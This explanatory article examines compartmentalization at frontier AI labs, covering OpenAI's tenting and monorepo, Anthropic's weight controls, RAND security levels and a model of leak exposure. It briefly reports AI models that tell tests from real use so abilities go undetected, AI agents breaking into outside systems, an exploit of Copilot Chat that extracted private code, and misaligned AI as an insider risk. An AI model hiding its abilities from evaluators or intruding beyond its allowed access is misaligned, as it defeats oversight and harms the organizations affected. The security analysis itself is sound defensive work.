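# Compartmentalization at frontier AI labs and who is left knowing the whole picture

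## What compartments are and why AI labs use them

Compartmentalization means splitting an organization's sensitive information into separate compartments and letting each person see only the ones their work requires. Armies and intelligence services have used it for generations. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), now use it too. They do so to limit the damage a spy or careless employee can cause, since people can give away only what they know. But the more finely a company divides its knowledge, the fewer people know enough to judge what the company as a whole is doing. In the extreme case, a few executives may be the only ones who know every large project under way and what the strongest models can do.

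### Compartments, need-to-know and reading in

A compartment is a body of information open only to the people named on an access list. The term comes from government secrecy. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Security Lexicon* (2013) defines it as a category of protected information with its own access list and its own "indoctrination", a briefing on what the secret is and how to keep it. Ordinary classification is hierarchical, so clearance for top secret material also covers the lower levels. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST describes a compartment as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information", which in practice means that a general with the highest clearance can still be denied access.

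Under the need-to-know rule, people get access to a compartment only if their task requires it, regardless of their rank or how much their employer trusts them. Reading someone in means formally admitting them to a compartment, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* uses the same phrase for projects at OpenAI.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out how people gain and lose access to the Pentagon's most tightly held projects. Suppose one of these projects needs a radar engineer. The manual forbids her to nominate herself, so someone already in the project has to nominate her and explain in writing why the work requires her. Security staff check her clearance and a questionnaire that she must have completed within the past year, the officials in charge of the project accept or dispute her need to know, and an approving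 official decides. If she is approved, she signs an agreement before anyone briefs her. The access request, her agreement and any later security lapses go into her personal file in an access database. When she no longer needs the information, a security officer debriefs her, reminds her that she must still keep it secret, and updates the database. If she refuses to sign the debriefing form, the officer goes through it aloud in front of a witness.

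A company can do much the same with less paperwork, using a project lead, a list of names, and folder and chat channel permissions that follow the list. People inside the compartment still choose who joins them, and an outsider can hardly ask to join a project she has never heard of.

### Training runs and internal deployment

Two stages in an AI model's life affect what a lab can keep secret. The first is the training run, the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. A frontier run uses a great many specialized chips, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of the largest at close to $1 billion. The term also covers later rounds of training on an existing model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.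 A model may therefore have changed a good deal since colleagues last used it.

The second stage is internal deployment, a company's use of its own model in its own work, either before releasing it publicly or without ever doing so. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition that also includes in-house versions of public models if they have stronger abilities, broader access to company systems or weaker safety filters than the versions customers get.

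Labs can use a model internally for weeks or months before announcing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, in internal use from February 24, 2026, and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. Some of that time goes to safety testing, which hardly anyone would want to shorten. But companies also have a commercial reason to wait, because a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner most when rivals cannot rent it. Both Delaney and colleagues and Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back more of their best systems for this reason. This forecast is plausible, but Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about present practice.

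A model can cause trouble before it is released. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, says that OpenAI stopped some "internal activities" with a new model in August 2026 over fears about the cyber threat it might pose. The same report mentions a Meta model, still in development, that had broken into another organization's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access.

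### Four things a lab may want to hide

People often speak of "AI secrets" as if there were one kind. There are at least four, and they attract different thieves.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, often billions of them or more. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. A foreign state may have the most to gain, because theft would spare it the cost of a training run and the need for chips that American export controls try to deny it. Delaney and Acharya add that a state hoping to reach the front of the field would have to steal an unreleased model, since labs have usually moved on to newer models by the time they release one. Criminals would also gain, because they could train away the safety measures and use the model for fraud or hacking. A rival company in the same country probably gains less, if only because openly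 selling a stolen model invites a lawsuit.

Being a very large file makes a model's weights easier to guard. An employee can use the model without being able to copy it.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger, and a researcher can take one to another employer simply by remembering it. Rival firms and states want these secrets because a good method works on their own models and leaves little sign of where it came from. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design their models, which Delaney and Acharya cite as proof that the danger is real. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call the protection of algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped", and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as a research problem separate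 from the security of weights. Encryption and locked-down servers do little to stop researchers from remembering a method or talking about it. Limiting who learns the method does more, so compartments are probably most useful for protecting this kind of secret.

Another secret is the existence of a project, including its codename and members. A competitor who learns of the project knows what a well-informed rival thinks is worth funding. A foreign intelligence service learns whom to approach, and a journalist gets a story. Criminals have little use for the information. OpenAI reportedly restricted even discussion of its o1 model, codenamed "Strawberry", a practice The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls "information tenting".

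The last kind of secret is what a model can do. A thief would like to know which model is worth stealing, and a rival would like to know how far behind it is. Journalists and investors also have reasons to ask, as do regulators and the lab's own safety staff, whose claim to an answer is much stronger than anyone's claim to the weights. The company has to discover a model's capabilities through testing before it can hide them, and the tests can miss things. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected. A person can therefore have access to a model's weights without knowing what it can do, while the few people who ran the latest evaluation do know.

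A lab can reveal one of these secrets and keep the rest. In the summer of 2025, the public knew that OpenAI had a model that could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the model was still months from release.

### Why labs compartmentalize, and what it costs them

The security case for compartments rests mainly on the risk from insiders. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with more than 20 experts and officials, describes North Korean operatives who took American IT jobs under stolen identities. It also describes a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for advanced AI training. The paper warns that one compromised employee could carry off years of research in minutes. Background checks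 reduce the risk but don't remove it, so the paper also recommends that labs strictly limit even vetted staff to what they need to know. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs and stands to profit from such advice, as the paper discloses. But the conviction doesn't depend on their judgement, and the reasoning is hard to fault, since each additional person who knows a method gives a recruiter another chance to find someone with debts or a grudge.

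Compartments also limit what honest employees can reveal by accident. Facts that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when combined, which security officials call the mosaic effect. An engineer who sees many projects may know more of these facts than she realizes, and one of her ordinary emails could be more useful to a spy than a document stolen from someone junior.

At least one developer has committed in its published safety framework to "internal compartmentalization" of training environments, code and model parameters if its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this commitment, and gives the company zero on one measure because its security thresholds contain no numbers. The commitment doesn't specify how many people would keep access or who would choose them.

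Advocates of compartments admit that they have drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues caution that excessive restriction slows research, deters talented recruits and creates single points of failure. Banerjee and Aarne give an example from data filtering, which AI developers use to remove material that an attacker may have planted in their training data. They recommend splitting the work between teams, so that one detects spam, for instance, while another looks for hidden messages. No ordinary member of either team then understands the complete set of filters well enough to help an attacker evade it. In a footnote, they concede that this lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole pipeline.

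In the footnote's example, a member of the spam team can say whether the spam filter works, but not whether the filters together are good enough. If she suspects they aren't, she lacks the access she would need to support an objection. If a company divides its entire research programme this way, its access lists begin to determine who is in a position to say that a model is too dangerous to use or that a project should stop.

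### Secrecy that protects and secrecy that conceals

Protective secrecy keeps information from people who would misuse it, such as thieves and foreign agents. Concealing secrecy keeps it from people who have a duty to judge the work or good grounds to object to it, such as a safety team, a board of directors, a regulator, or sometimes colleagues. An access list isn't enough to tell the two apart, because it names only the people who have access, not those the company shut out or why.

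A compartment that protects a trade secret can look the same to nearly everyone as one that hides a safety problem. An engineer who asks about a project may get the same polite refusal, that she has no need to know, whether it involves a training method worth millions to a rival or a model that did something alarming in testing. The manager who refuses her quite possibly doesn't know which it is either. The Department of Defense manual ties need-to-know to a "lawful and authorized" function, which gives some protection against abuse, but people outside a compartment cannot check whether the function is lawful. The manual therefore provides for outside inspections, some of them without notice. A company's compartments get such inspections only if someone arranges them.

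A company also has a legitimate legal reason to restrict access to information. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, explains that American law treats information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, has economic value for that reason, and has an owner who takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A careless firm can therefore lose its protection. The article also notes a paradox with software, which is that nobody can tell whether code deserves trade secret status without examining it, yet disclosing it for examination could destroy that status. Outsiders who doubt the reasons for a sealed AI project face a similar problem, because they cannot check those reasons without access to the project.

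Executives might exploit compartments to deceive the people who are supposed to check on them. Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the possible insider threats, and cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents for what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Those cases show that the leaders of large or celebrated companies sometimes deceive their overseers, but they are not evidence that any AI lab is doing so. Compartments can also cause harm when everyone acts in good faith. A compartment that a company set up to keep a method from its rivals will also keep a worrying test result from the safety team if the result is in the same folder.

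## How OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs restrict internal knowledge

Most of what the public knows about compartmentalization at OpenAI comes from unnamed insiders who talked to journalists. Anthropic has published its own account of how it guards model weights, which is easier to rely on than the OpenAI reports but reveals less about who is allowed to know what.

### Tenting at OpenAI

The word "tenting" became widely known in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported on new security rules at OpenAI, citing several unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes that report, only staff who had been read in to a tented project could see information about it, and the restrictions between teams covered code, data and even conversations. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that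 the limits on discussing o1 applied even in shared office space. City AM describes even senior staff as cut off from one another's work, depending on the project.

At about the same time, OpenAI reportedly also put fingerprint scanners on some doors, kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, and adopted a "deny-by-default" rule, under which no internal system may connect to the internet without approval. The scanners can enforce an access list by keeping unlisted colleagues out of a room. The offline computers and the internet rule make it harder to send files out of the building, but everyone who works on those machines still knows what is on them.

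At least four outlets retold the Financial Times story, but they all depend on the same unnamed people, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, and City AM reports that OpenAI denied reacting to any specific breach. Neither statement confirms the details. Still, the account is specific, and OpenAI had brought in people who would know how such a system works. Its security chief came from Palantir, a data company with many military and government customers, and the retired general Paul Nakasone had joined its board.

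The reported motive fits the measures poorly. According to McKay, the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Tents do not prevent distillation, because anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers. Perhaps the scare gave OpenAI's security staff the backing for changes they already wanted.

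### The shared code underneath

In November 2026, AsiaOne carried *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five unnamed people. It reported that staff had been warning top executives and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

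The cause was a monorepo, a single repository holding most of a company's code. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains why a monorepo is hard to divide. GitHub, which OpenAI uses to host its monorepo, grants read access only to whole repositories. A company can require a particular engineer's approval for changes to a folder, but it can't let someone read one folder and hide another from them. A project inside the monorepo therefore has no access list of its own, and everyone with access to the repository is in effect cleared to know about the project.

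The monorepo's size and complexity may have partly protected it for years, since a thief would have had to know where to look. But AI agents can now search that much code quickly. Curious employees could use them too, though the Reuters sources were worried about thieves and foreign governments.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 are therefore compatible, since OpenAI may well have restricted access to a few projects such as o1 while leaving most of its code open to most engineers. If so, an ordinary engineer could learn a great deal about the company's work without learning about its most important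 projects.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter controls for its most capable models because of the hacking abilities it expected Astra, a model then in development, to have. They include isolated testing environments, limits on the networks and tools a model can use, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. These controls restrict what a model can reach and who can copy it, but they don't determine which employees may know what Astra can do.

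One of Reuters' unnamed sources also said that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of the effort, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August. This is one of the few insider claims with some support on the record. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), the company has said that 25% of its product engineers took part in a "security sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. On November 2, OpenAI announced another sprint, this time with researchers from the security startup Cathedral.

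Around the start of October, OpenAI parted with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that all three worked on safety. OpenAI's accusation doesn't establish whether the rules protected a secret worth stealing or kept a problem from people who should have known about it. Whatever the three did, their colleagues now know they can lose their jobs for mishandling information, and safety researchers often have good reasons to ask about other teams' models.

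### Anthropic's locks, and the people they don't cover

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls the company uses to protect the weights of its more dangerous models. These models fall under "ASL-3", the company's name for a set of stronger safeguards.

At Anthropic, an engineer who needs access to a set of model weights must get approval from a second employee. She can log in only with a physical security key, from a device that Anthropic manages and has explicitly authorized, and the device runs only pre-approved software. If her cloud account has special privileges, she must log in again every hour. A thief who steals her credentials can't use them from his own computer, because the sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. Anthropic also segments its network, isolating systems of different sensitivity from one another,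 so that someone who breaks into an ordinary office system can't easily reach the weights.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. It designed the limit for very large files, and the limit does little to protect algorithmic secrets. To take hypothetical figures, a two-terabyte model would need about 44 hours to leave at 100 megabits per second, which would give security staff time to notice, but a two-page description of a new training method would need only a fraction of a second.

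Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, as well as "unsophisticated insiders". It says they do not cover "sophisticated insiders" or state programmes that target the company specifically, including those that work by compromising an insider. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access alone, regardless of training, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request it for a limited time. A careless engineer with the right permissions would count as sophisticated, and so would the engineer in the example.

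So the approval rule applies to people against whom Anthropic does not claim to be secure. Needing a colleague's approval still makes theft harder for a lone insider, though it fails if two people collude or the colleague approves requests without much thought. But controls of this kind work best against people who have no need to access the weights, which limits what the company could gain from compartments. For people who do need access, the main remaining options are to have fewer of them and to watch them more closely. Anthropic writes that defending against such insiders takes investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

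None of the ten controls is a rule about who may know that a project exists, but Anthropic may still have such a rule. The company removed an entire appendix and some details about second-person approval from the public version of the report, citing public safety. It describes Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as widely used in research, model training and security work. Hundreds of employees may have known from daily experience what that model could do without being able to copy it. The report also covers, by category, models that only Anthropic's staff use.

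### Whether compartments would have stopped the leaks

Labs have had enough leaks and intrusions to justify more secrecy. These incidents had different causes, and compartmentalization would have helped with only some of them.

In March 2026, Anthropic left drafts about the unannounced Claude Mythos in a folder that anyone could read. Days later, the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, also became public. Neither exposure required a spy or an employee who knew too much. Tighter compartmentalization might have reduced the chance of a mistake by limiting how many people handled the Mythos drafts, but someone still has to prepare an announcement, and one wrong setting can make a folder public no matter how few employees had access to it. The people who release Claude Code need its source code, so any access list would have included them. Automatic checks on what the company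 is about to make public would probably have helped more than further compartmentalization.

An intrusion at OpenAI that summer was a much better argument for compartmentalization. Researchers at the security startup Hacktron exploited a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum, took over an employee's account, and used it to reach the internal monorepo. By Plumb's account, this took less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, stopped without reading the code, and reported the flaws. If they had been thieves, one employee's account would have given them the code of many projects. Separate repositories would have limited them to that employee's projects, even though the break-in would still have been possible.

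An earlier breach would similarly have exposed less if OpenAI's staff had kept each project in its own closed channel. A hacker got into the company's internal messages, where he could read staff discussions of its technology. Fortune (2024) notes that OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not disclose it publicly. The public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

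eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral's researchers used AI agents in October 2026 to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that it exposed no model weights. That is consistent with a well-segmented network but is weak evidence of one, because the researchers may not have tried to get further. Compartmentalizing a research project doesn't protect salary records, and it protects internal messages only if people in the project keep their discussions inside the compartment.

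Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, and prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the Justice Department's press release, staff found the device around September 30, plugged into the back of a television. They determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier and concealed it in toilet paper. The engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. His defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

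If the charge is true, the restriction on the room kept an employee from simply attending executives' discussions or looking them up, so he planted a recorder. Officials believe he was after sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Dividing research more finely would not have protected that room, and might have made it a better target, because when engineers each know only one part of the work, a spy has more reason to go after the few people who discuss all of it.

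The complaint also describes searches that compartments could have limited. Prosecutors say the engineer used an internal tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. A court filing says he used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Each answer was probably harmless alone, but an assistant that searches everything an employee is allowed to open can combine such facts in minutes. A lab's access lists therefore only work if they also apply to the assistant.

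Google's best-known insider case was more conventional. The engineer convicted of stealing its AI trade secrets had been secretly working for two China-based technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Compartmentalization can keep an employee from taking his colleagues' work, but not the material his own job requires him to see.

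### What restriction costs in speed and collaboration

The people who described tenting to the Financial Times also complained about it. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one of them said. Under an all-or-nothing rule, if a chip specialist could speed up one step in the training of a sealed model, the project's leaders would have to either show her the whole project or do without her help. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, and City AM reports that teams were frustrated. These accounts all rely on the same unnamed sources, none of whom said how long the delay was.

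The pause in August 2026 gives a more definite idea of how much security can delay a company racing its rivals, although the cause was a new security standard and not tenting. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), whose title refers to a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at a platform for sharing models, reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research workloads related to Astra or to hacking.

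Competition may also explain why labs have tolerated weak security for so long. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Reuters' unnamed sources similarly said that new controls take up engineers' time and slow the work. Reuters also noted that the labs' comparatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work. City AM raises another drawback of tighter security, that fear of Chinese espionage can turn into suspicion of Silicon Valley's technical staff, many of whom are of Asian descent.

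The Financial Times' source, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that OpenAI gradually began admitting staff to the particular projects their work required, while still keeping them out of the rest. This seems to have been a response to the complaints. The change should help the chip specialist, who can now do her part of the work on the model, though she may never see the rest of the project.

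## How sealing projects cuts leak damage and shrinks the group that sees everything

A small model with invented numbers roughly shows what a lab gains and loses by using compartments. The lab has N employees and K equally valuable compartments, and managers give each employee access to m of them. An employee who leaks everything she knows exposes m/K of the lab's secrets.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees (N) and 20 compartments (K), and each employee has access to two compartments (m). A single leaker can expose 10% of the lab's secrets, compared with 100% if there were no compartments and every employee knew everything. Each compartment has about 200 members, so a spy who wants one particular secret has about 200 people to target instead of 2,000. The protection weakens as the number of leakers grows. On average, five random leakers would expose 41% of the secrets, and ten would expose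 65%.

Before the change, all 2,000 employees had whole-picture knowledge, meaning they knew every significant project and what the strongest models could do. Afterwards, only people whose role exempts them from the rule have that knowledge. If there are five of them, the damage from one ordinary leaker has fallen by a factor of 10 and the number of people who see everything by a factor of 400.

### How many employees it would take to see everything

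Ordinary employees could still recover the whole picture by pooling what they know. The chance that a random employee is outside a given compartment is 1 − m/K, or 0.9. The chance that n employees are all outside it is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one of them is inside is 1 minus that. For the group to cover all K compartments, this has to hold K times over, which gives

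(1 − (1 − m/K)^n)^K

For ten people the answer is about 0.02%. The odds become even at about 32 people.

The formula treats each compartment as a separate draw, so people belong to two compartments only on average. If everyone belongs to exactly two, ten people can cover all 20 only if no two of them share a compartment, which has a chance of about one in 26 million. The number of people needed for an even chance of covering all 20 rises only from 32 to 33.

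The table varies m and keeps 2,000 employees and 20 compartments.

| Compartments per employee | Share one leaker exposes | Members per compartment | Random employees needed for even odds of covering everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no restriction) | 100% | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 20% | 400 | 15 |
| 2 | 10% | 200 | 32 |
| 1 | 5% | 100 | 66 |

At the lower end of the table, halving the damage a leaker can do roughly doubles the number of people who would have to pool what they know.

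If each person belongs to two compartments, ten well-chosen people could assemble the whole picture, but whoever chose them would need to know who is in which compartment. An executive exempt from the restrictions could gather them in an afternoon, while an ordinary employee would have to find the other nine without seeing the access lists and persuade them to break the rules.

Some dangers show up only when someone puts two facts together, such as that one team's model is good at finding software flaws and that another team has just given it wider access to the company's systems. Twenty compartments make 190 possible pairs, so if each of the 2,000 employees belongs to exactly two compartments, only ten or eleven people belong to both compartments in any given pair. If recognizing the danger requires facts from three compartments, no ordinary employee has them all.

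*A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models*, a 2026 mathematical logic paper about knowledge in general rather than companies, reviews a definition under which a fact is someone's secret if only that person knows it. By that definition, none of the 20 projects is a secret, because each has about 200 members. But if the chief executive were the only exempt person, the combined contents of all 20 would be his or her secret, even though hundreds of people knew each part.

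### Where real labs differ from the model

Real access lists are far from random because they follow the work, and the most sensitive projects tend to have the shortest lists. Pooling therefore works worst for the projects a worried colleague would most want to hear about. If one of the 20 compartments had ten members instead of 200, a random group would need about 134 employees for even odds of including at least one of them.

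Access lists also show only who has access now, but people remember what they saw before. An employee who starts with two compartments and swaps one of them for a new one every year has known five after three years, or 25% of the total. She could leak more as a result, but she would also be a more useful witness. Old methods do lose value, so a training trick from three years ago may be worth little to a thief. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

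Some compartments are also worth more than others. If one of them held half of the lab's value and the other 19 shared the rest, the average damage from a random leaker would still be 10%. But one employee in ten could expose about 53%, and a competent spy would look for one of those employees. A lab's most valuable secrets may also be easy to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design today's language models are built on. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

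Secrets can also be worth more together. A training recipe may be of limited use without the data it was tuned for. If all the value lay in pairs of compartments, one leaker with two compartments would expose one of the 190 pairs, or about 0.5%. Two leakers with four compartments between them would expose six pairs, or about 3%. Compartments would then protect against a lone leaker even better than the simple model suggests, but each additional leaker would do more harm than the one before.

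The model also assumes that people learn nothing about compartments they are not in. According to *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, a theoretical paper, this requires that outsiders never know any fact that depends on the protected party's state. Few workplaces could meet this standard. If three specialists in chip efficiency disappear from an engineer's floor in the same week, she can guess what kind of work is going on in a compartment she has never entered. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) describes this as indirect information flow, in which someone learns of an event by correlating it with something she can observe.

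One way to measure such learning is by how much it reduces an observer's uncertainty, an approach that *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reviews. Suppose a rival thinks a sealed project could be any of 16 equally likely things. The rival has four bits of uncertainty, because identifying the project would take four yes-or-no questions. A job advertisement that rules out 12 of the 16 halves that uncertainty to two bits, although under the simple model nothing has leaked.

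Inference helps both spies and worried employees, but it probably helps spies more. A rival can test a guessed method on its own chips, while an employee who guesses that a sealed model is dangerous usually can't test that guess, and her managers can dismiss it more easily than a document.

Information also leaks when people talk. *Knowledge and Security* points out that access rules control the release of information but don't stop it from spreading afterwards. Buck reports in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer things that seem to be important proprietary secrets. He also often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another.

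Buck guesses that, despite "some compartmentalization", being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. He is unsure of his broader conclusions, and his estimate is about information useful for safety, not the share of compartments an employee can see. But if it is roughly right, today's labs are closer to the second row of the table, where five random employees have even odds of together covering everything, than to the fourth. That would mean compartments have given them only modest protection so far, and that many people still know most of what is going on.

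### The executive who is in every compartment

Exempting five people raises the average damage from a random leaker only slightly, from 10% to about 10.2%. But attackers don't choose their victims at random. If one successful attack in ten hits an exempt executive, the average damage is 19%, and if half do, it is 55%. Each exempt account is a single point of failure, because whoever controls it can open every compartment.

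Spies have long bugged the rooms where leaders talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device that American intelligence didn't find until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted devices in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. If the charges are true, the recorder that OpenAI's staff found behind a conference room television in 2026 was a cruder device used for the same purpose.

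A lab can reduce this risk without keeping its leaders ignorant. An executive may be entitled to ask about every project without having an account that opens every folder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe administrative access that expires once a specific task is done, and a rule that nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. With these controls, someone who stole the executive's password would get much less than the executive knows, though a hidden microphone would get around both.

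AI tools can have exemptions, as executives do. A coding assistant that can search the company's whole codebase in effect has access to every compartment, and its suggestions may contain code that the engineer using it isn't allowed to see. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from private repositories. An assistant can leak secrets without intending harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff, and quotes an official American definition of such risks that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

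### What RAND's security levels ask of insiders

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, including senior members of the research team. Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards do not cover insiders with standing access to model weights, so those safeguards fall short of SL3 in this respect.

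RAND's advice for SL3 includes cutting the number of people authorized to access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab reduced that number to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme to unpublished methods, with parallel levels ISL1 to ISL5. At ISL2, managers informally limit who hears about sensitive research. ISL3 adds formal access lists, codewords, a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and monitoring of what passes between compartments. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and no single insider should be able to obtain the complete set of methods. Taken literally, that includes the chief executive. At ISL5, anyone in one of the most sensitive compartments works in no other, as in the last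 row of the table. The report concedes that this is particularly hard in AI research, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

It follows an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, through the levels. She chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on it. With no compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL3, someone inside the recipe's compartment writes her a summary that leaves out the recipe, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. By ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through administrators who may not see its technical content.

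The alerts are meant to catch a spy who collects material from one compartment after another, but a safety researcher who asks several teams what their models can do would produce much the same pattern. At ISL5 she would also have trouble finding anyone to ask. The figure of 66 people in the table's last row is therefore theoretical, because those people could pool their knowledge only if they could find one another.

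Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two purposes for compartment boundaries: limiting the "blast radius" of a compromise, and reducing the number of people with complete knowledge of the most sensitive techniques. The second purpose makes sense for techniques, since everyone who knows them all is a target. But the panel was not chosen to decide whether the people who lose that knowledge should also be kept from knowing what the models can do, which is a question about oversight. Of its 20 experts, four had a background in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human espionage, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The levels also rest on these experts' ratings, not on counts of leaks before and after a lab introduced compartments.

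Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, the highest level, with personnel security as one of its five parts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, are helping to write a standard that covers insiders as well as hackers.

### Restricting copies instead of knowledge

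The model treats knowing a secret and being able to take it as the same thing, which is wrong for model weights. RAND recommends that even authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the system, and at SL5 even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND expects these restricted interfaces to considerably ease the dispute over how many people should have access, because a lab can let many people use a model when few of them could steal it. Its experts argued heatedly about the limits on transfer speed, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

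Some labs may have had simpler security problems to fix. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's benchmark prohibits this at SL2 and above, and moving the files to a server wouldn't reduce what anyone knows.

Labs can restrict copies of documents too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list software that blocks suspicious transfers, limits on screenshots and copying text, files that expire, and hidden markers that identify whose copy leaked. These measures let employees read about a project but make it harder or riskier to take evidence away. They also list the "canary trap", which does affect what people know. A lab gives different employees slightly altered versions of a recipe or document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Colleagues who later compared notes might find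 that their facts didn't match, and not know why.

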